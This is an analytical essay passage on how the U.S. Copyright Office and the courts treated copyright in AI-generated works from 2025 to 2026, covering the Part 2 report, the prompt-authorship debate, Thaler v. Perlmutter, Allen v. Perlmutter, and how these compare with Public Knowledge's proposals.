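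Like Doctorow, Public Knowledge's Garcia and Rose blamed concentrated buyers, doubted that "more copyright" would give creators a living wage, and supported unions. Like Creative Commons, they valued sharing and accepted that wholly machine-made work gets no copyright. But they did not argue that the lack of copyright gives studios a reason to hire people, or that AI output should stay free for others to build on. They also did not place the burden of proof on supporters of a new right, or say whether AI developers already had enough incentive.

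### The Copyright Office's answer

The U.S. Copyright Office rejected the idea of a new right in the policy chapter of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published on January 29, 2025. Most commenters who addressed such a right opposed it. The report cites Public Knowledge's comment once, in a footnote listing supporters of a sui generis right. The footnote quotes the passage on cheaper registration and lighter documentation but leaves out the five- or ten-year term and the Claims Board.

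The Office doubted that anyone needed a new incentive. AI developers already had patents, copyright in their code, trade secrets, investment and the advantage of being first to market, and their products were spreading quickly. Hugging Face, an AI company, told the Office that the hope of owning output drove little or no innovation in generative AI.

The Office also feared that large volumes of AI-generated work would crowd out human work and make it harder for authors to earn a living. Universal Music Group, which has a stake in the outcome, had reported an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks, which it said threatened to dilute musicians' royalties. This growth began without any new right, so refusing one will not stop it, though granting one could make it more profitable.

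Garcia and Rose had described the same flood of AI-generated works and still thought a new right was worth exploring. The Office's reply is convincing against rights in wholly machine-made output, which would reward whoever could generate the most. It answers Public Knowledge less fully, because the Office did not consider whether small creators would benefit from a cheaper and shorter alternative to copyright. The Office mentioned earlier sui generis rights for semiconductor designs and boat hulls, but found that limited experience with them offered little guidance for AI.

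Some commenters argued that protecting AI output would help artists with disabilities. The Office replied that their examples involved AI as a tool, which copyright already allows. The country singer Randy Travis has had limited speech since a stroke. For a new song, his team recorded another singer and used AI to convert that performance into Travis's voice, keeping the original phrasing and timing. The Office registered the recording because the AI had not generated the expression.

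Others warned that creative business would move to countries with stronger protection. British law, for example, gives fifty years of protection to computer-generated works without a human author. But the Office noted that nobody yet knew whether that law would apply to generative AI, which it predates. The Office saw no clear gap between countries so far, and added that the US Constitution would bind Congress whatever other countries did.

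Companies including Microsoft had also complained that uncertainty about ownership made AI-assisted works harder to sell. The Office sympathized but doubted that a statute could draw a much clearer line, because the answer depends on how a person made each work. It recommended no change in the law and expected the courts to give further guidance, including when they reviewed its refusals.

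## How the Copyright Office and the courts drew the line, 2025 to 2026

Garcia and Rose had called the human authorship rule clear at both ends and unworkable in the middle. The Copyright Office tried to clarify the cases in the middle in its Part 2 report of January 29, 2025. Meanwhile, Stephen Thaler and Jason Allen each went to court over the Office's refusal to register a picture. Thaler's case concerned a picture that he said no human had made, while Allen's concerns one he made with more than 600 prompts.

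### AI as an assistant

The U.S. Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments, about half of which discussed whether AI output can be copyrighted. The vast majority agreed that wholly AI-generated material cannot be and that existing law was adequate. Commenters disagreed about works with some human contribution. The Office's notice announcing the report, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), gives the test for copyright as whether a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements".

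Using AI merely to help with a task does not affect copyright. Commenters' examples were making an actor look younger and removing a crowd from a scene. The same is true when a songwriter asks an AI system for ideas, or a novelist asks it for an outline, and then writes the work without incorporating the output. The Office looks more closely when the system makes expressive choices in a person's place. The distinction depends on how someone uses a program, so the same program can fall into either category. Here the Office agrees with Bergmayer, who wanted copyright for artists who work with AI tools.

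### Why a detailed prompt is not enough

The Office kept its 2023 position that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not make a user the author of the output. It reasoned that even a long prompt full of expressive details conveys only ideas, which copyright does not protect, because the system still determines how to carry them out. It relied on cases about commissioned work, including *CCNV v. Reid* and *Andrien*, in which a printer merely transcribed a client's maps.

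To illustrate the gap between prompt and picture, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified foggy, stormy weather, highly detailed wood, a centered composition and several kinds of lighting. Gemini produced the cat, the glasses and the pipe but left out the detailed wood. It filled in details the prompt had not mentioned, such as the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, Gemini produced a very different cat.

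The test is a good illustration but a limited proof, partly because much of the prompt consisted of stock phrases about image quality, which left an unusual amount of the picture unspecified. A newer system might include the wood, and a more patient user could specify the breed and the pose. The second cat is weaker evidence than the first because some systems let users repeat a result. Midjourney users, for example, can get nearly identical pictures from the same prompt by setting the "seed", the number that fixes the random starting point. But being able to repeat a picture does not mean that the user determined what was in it.

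Some commenters argued that repeatedly revising prompts gives the user control. The Office replied that each revision rolls the dice again, giving the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over them. Under *Feist*, the time spent revising does not make the result copyrightable either.

Under another theory, "authorship by adoption", a user would become an author by accepting a result they had not planned. The theory goes back to *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings, in which the court suggested that a copyist startled by thunder could adopt the resulting slip as their own. The law professor Daniel Gervais countered that a shopper who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery does not become its author by choosing it. The Office agreed with Gervais. Unlike the shopper, an engraver whose hand slips has still made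 the engraving.

The Office also answered the comparison with Jackson Pollock, noting that he chose the colors and layers and applied the paint himself. It now said that the issue is how much control the human has, not whether the outcome is predictable. This test is better than the letter's emphasis on prediction, though it leaves open how much control is enough.

Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag had urged the Office to recognize a person as an author when their prompt specifies an image in enough detail for the output to reflect their original conception. Their argument recalls *Burrow-Giles*, in which the Supreme Court stressed that the photograph embodied Sarony's own conception. The Office answers that a conception is only an idea until someone gives it a particular form, and Sarony arranged the actual scene in front of the camera. His case therefore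 supports the professors only if a written description can give an image its form as his posing and lighting did, which is more plausible for a page of exact instructions than for a one-sentence prompt.

The Beijing Internet Court also required a human author, but it reached a different result in November 2023. It held that a man who made a picture with Stable Diffusion, another image generator, was the picture's author because he had selected more than 150 prompts and then made further adjustments. The ruling does not bind other courts, even in China, but it shows that requiring a human author does not by itself settle whether prompting can make someone an author.

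The Office wrote that "a different conclusion may be called for" if users gain enough control over the expressive elements of an output. In theory, a system could follow instructions so closely that its own role became mechanical. But technical progress could also reduce users' control. ChatGPT, for example, writes its own detailed prompts for the image generator DALL-E 3, so the words that produce the picture may not be the user's.

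Public Knowledge had not taken a position on whether a long series of prompts could make someone an author, so the Office's answer is compatible with the group's 2023 documents but does not follow from them.

### Drawings, edits and arrangements

A user has a stronger copyright claim when the output visibly contains something they made. Kris Kashtanova, the artist behind *Zarya of the Dawn*, drew a masklike face with roses by hand and had an AI system turn it into a realistic picture of a cyborg woman. The outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems and leaves are still visible in the picture. Kashtanova disclaimed the AI's additions, such as the lifelike lips and the lighting, and the Office registered the picture, *Rose Enigma*, in March 2023. The registration covers only the parts of Kashtanova's drawing that remain clearly perceptible.

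The Office calls such a drawing an expressive input. Kashtanova had already drawn the lines, whereas a prompt describing the same face would have left the system to draw them. Text can be an expressive input too, and the Office gives the example of a writer who uploads a first-person story and has AI convert it to the third person.

People can also gain protection by changing or arranging what the system produces. Midjourney lets users mark part of a picture and generate it again from a new prompt. In Midjourney's demonstration, a user replaces part of a meadow trail with a stream. The U.S. Copyright Office thought such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a person control the selection and placement of individual elements. Whether the result is creative enough depends on the case, but arranging only two or three elements usually doesn't qualify.

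The day after it published the report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which Kent Keirsey had made by regenerating selected areas in this way. The distinction is thin, because each regeneration also starts from a prompt. A person who generates a whole picture hundreds of times holds no copyright in the result, while someone who does the same to many small areas may hold copyright in the arrangement. Garcia and Rose had warned about this kind of difficulty. The Office agreed that few bright lines were possible, but it thought judging each case under existing law would suffice.

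### Thaler v. Perlmutter

On May 19, 2019, Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by an AI system he had built and named the Creativity Machine. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), he listed the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine".

The Office refused because no human had created the work. Thaler asked it to reconsider. He agreed the picture lacked traditional human authorship, but argued that requiring it was unconstitutional and had no basis in the statute. He said court opinions "from the Gilded Age" could not settle the matter. After a second refusal, he added that he owned the picture as a work made for hire, with the machine as his employee. The Office's Review Board rejected that too in February 2022, noting that he had no contract with the machine.

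Thaler then sued Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Office as Register of Copyrights. In August 2023, District Judge Beryl Howell upheld the refusal and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright", according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Howell also rejected Thaler's work-made-for-hire argument because the machine never had a copyright that could pass to him.

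The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals affirmed on March 18, 2025. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Patricia Millett, writing for all three judges, looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word:

- An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and a machine cannot own property.
- Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, but a machine has no life in that sense.
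- After an author's death, the right to end an earlier transfer of the copyright passes to a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren.
- An owner must sign a document to transfer a copyright, and a machine has no legal signature.
- The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, and a machine does not intend anything.
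- Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that people own, maintain and repair.

None of these points is decisive alone. An author need not have children, and in the nineteenth century married women counted as authors even though the law barred them from owning their copyrights. Millett relied on the provisions taken together, which makes her reading hard to refute. Thaler's main textual reply was a dictionary definition of an author as "one that originates or creates something", which does not explain how provisions about an author's widow could apply to a machine.

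Millett also relied on history. The Office had formally adopted the human authorship rule in 1973, three years before Congress passed the current Act. A commission that Congress created to study new technology later called the computer an "inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do. This supports the view that Congress did not think of computers as authors in 1976, but the description fits Midjourney poorly. If Midjourney did only what people directed it to do, Allen would have a much stronger claim to his picture.

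The work-made-for-hire rule did not help Thaler on appeal either. It allows an employer, including a company, to be "considered the author", but in Millett's reading, a human must first create the work.

Thaler also argued that the rule would discourage people from building and using creative machines. Millett answered that people can still seek copyright in works they make with AI's assistance, and that machines do not respond to economic incentives. If the rule did reduce creative work, Congress would have to decide how to respond.

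Law professors led by Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid supported Thaler on appeal, and the Artificial Inventor Project also lists a brief from them at the Supreme Court. In the appeal, they called the Office's guidelines "somewhat paradoxical" because applicants must demonstrate a human contribution within works that AI generated. This objection has some force when the human and AI contributions to a picture are hard to separate. It helped Thaler less, because he had told the Office that there was no human contribution. Millett cited the professors' appeal brief as part of a wider disagreement about AI-assisted works, which she did not need to resolve.

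The D.C. Circuit left two larger questions undecided. The Office had argued that the Constitution requires a human author, which would prevent Congress from extending copyright to machine-made works by amending the Act. The judges did not rule on this because the Act was enough to decide the case. They also did not decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler the author. In the district court, he had claimed for the first time that he directed the machine, and Howell held that he had waived the argument by not raising it with the Office. On appeal he challenged that finding in a single sentence, which the judges considered too little.

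Millett wrote that the author of a work made with AI may be the person who "created, operated, or used" the system. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* concludes from this that the human authorship rule will have little practical effect, because an application can simply name a person as the author instead of the machine. That reads too much into a passing remark. The court did not say how much that person must contribute, and the Office had already refused protection for Kashtanova's Midjourney images even though the application named a human author.

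The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). The Court hears such an appeal only if at least four of the nine justices vote to take it. Its refusal was not a ruling on AI authorship, sets no precedent, and does not mean the justices agree with the lower court. The D.C. Circuit's decision still binds federal trial courts in Washington, D.C., but appeals courts elsewhere may follow it or disagree.

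Thaler lost on a point that Public Knowledge had accepted in 2023, when Garcia and Rose wrote that a work made entirely by AI gets no copyright. The case did less to confirm Bergmayer's view that rights belong to users and not toolmakers, because Thaler was both and the court did not decide whether either role gave him rights.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

Allen's case raises the question that Thaler's left open. The Office refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, and Allen sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024. By his account, his prompts covered the subject, tone, colors, composition and era, and Midjourney returned four pictures each time. He chose one, had the program generate variations of it, and edited the version he liked best.

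In August 2025 Allen asked the court to rule in his favor without a trial, and compared his use of AI to the use of a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. He accuses the Office of a double standard for granting photographers copyright even when chance affects their pictures, while requiring AI users to prove precise control. Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting him, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. Lee had told the Office in 2023, however, that a prompt of one or two words was unlikely to be enough for copyright.

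The U.S. Copyright Office replied in January 2026 that Allen had supplied ideas and that Midjourney's training data and random starting noise had determined most of the image. Allen had declined to register only his own edits. That registration would have given him much less than he wanted, because anyone could still have copied the underlying Midjourney image.

Allen's refusal to show the Office his prompts may hurt his case. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the evidence the agency had, so the judge has Allen's general description but not the prompts. Even a judge who agreed with Samuelson, Sprigman and Sag would struggle to tell which details of the picture Allen had specified. Garcia and Rose suggest that applicants "show their work", which would have given the judge the prompts, whichever side they favored.

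The judge must decide independently what the Copyright Act means, but defers to the Office's factual findings if the record reasonably supports them. So Allen could lose because the Office's findings about Midjourney were reasonable, without the court ruling that prompts can never be enough. If he wins, the court might only tell the Office to reconsider his case. The lawsuit was still pending on May 28, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and there was no news of a ruling by early December.

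Public Knowledge's documents do not clearly support either side. Bergmayer also compared AI users to photographers, but to explain how narrow the users' rights would be. Garcia and Rose accepted the Office's refusal to protect AI-generated elements, the rule Allen is challenging.

A second lawsuit tests the rule on expressive inputs. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI program render it in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office's Review Board refused registration in December 2023, and Sahni sued in California on May 8, 2026. IP & Media Law Updates considers his facts potentially stronger than Allen's because his own photograph is visible in the result. The Office, however, found that the output, unlike *Rose Enigma*, did not clearly show the photograph he had put in. Choosing van Gogh's style adds little to Sahni's claim, since copyright does not protect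 style. Bergmayer had also opposed ownership of a general style.

A court could also answer the question in the lawsuit between Do Big and Mementum Lab over Tung Tung Sahur. NPR reported in August 2026 that the character's creator used seven prompts, so a claim based on prompting alone would be weaker than Allen's.

### More than 7,000 registrations

Perlmutter told a Senate subcommittee on May 12, 2026, that the Office had registered more than 7,000 claims in which the applicant had disclaimed AI-generated material (Donaldson, *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*, 2026). A work can therefore be registered even if it contains AI-generated material, but the registration excludes that material.

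The number is small compared with the roughly half a million applications the Office examines each year. It only partly eases Garcia and Rose's earlier concern about enforcement. Thousands of applicants have managed to disclaim AI material, but the number doesn't show how many others should have.
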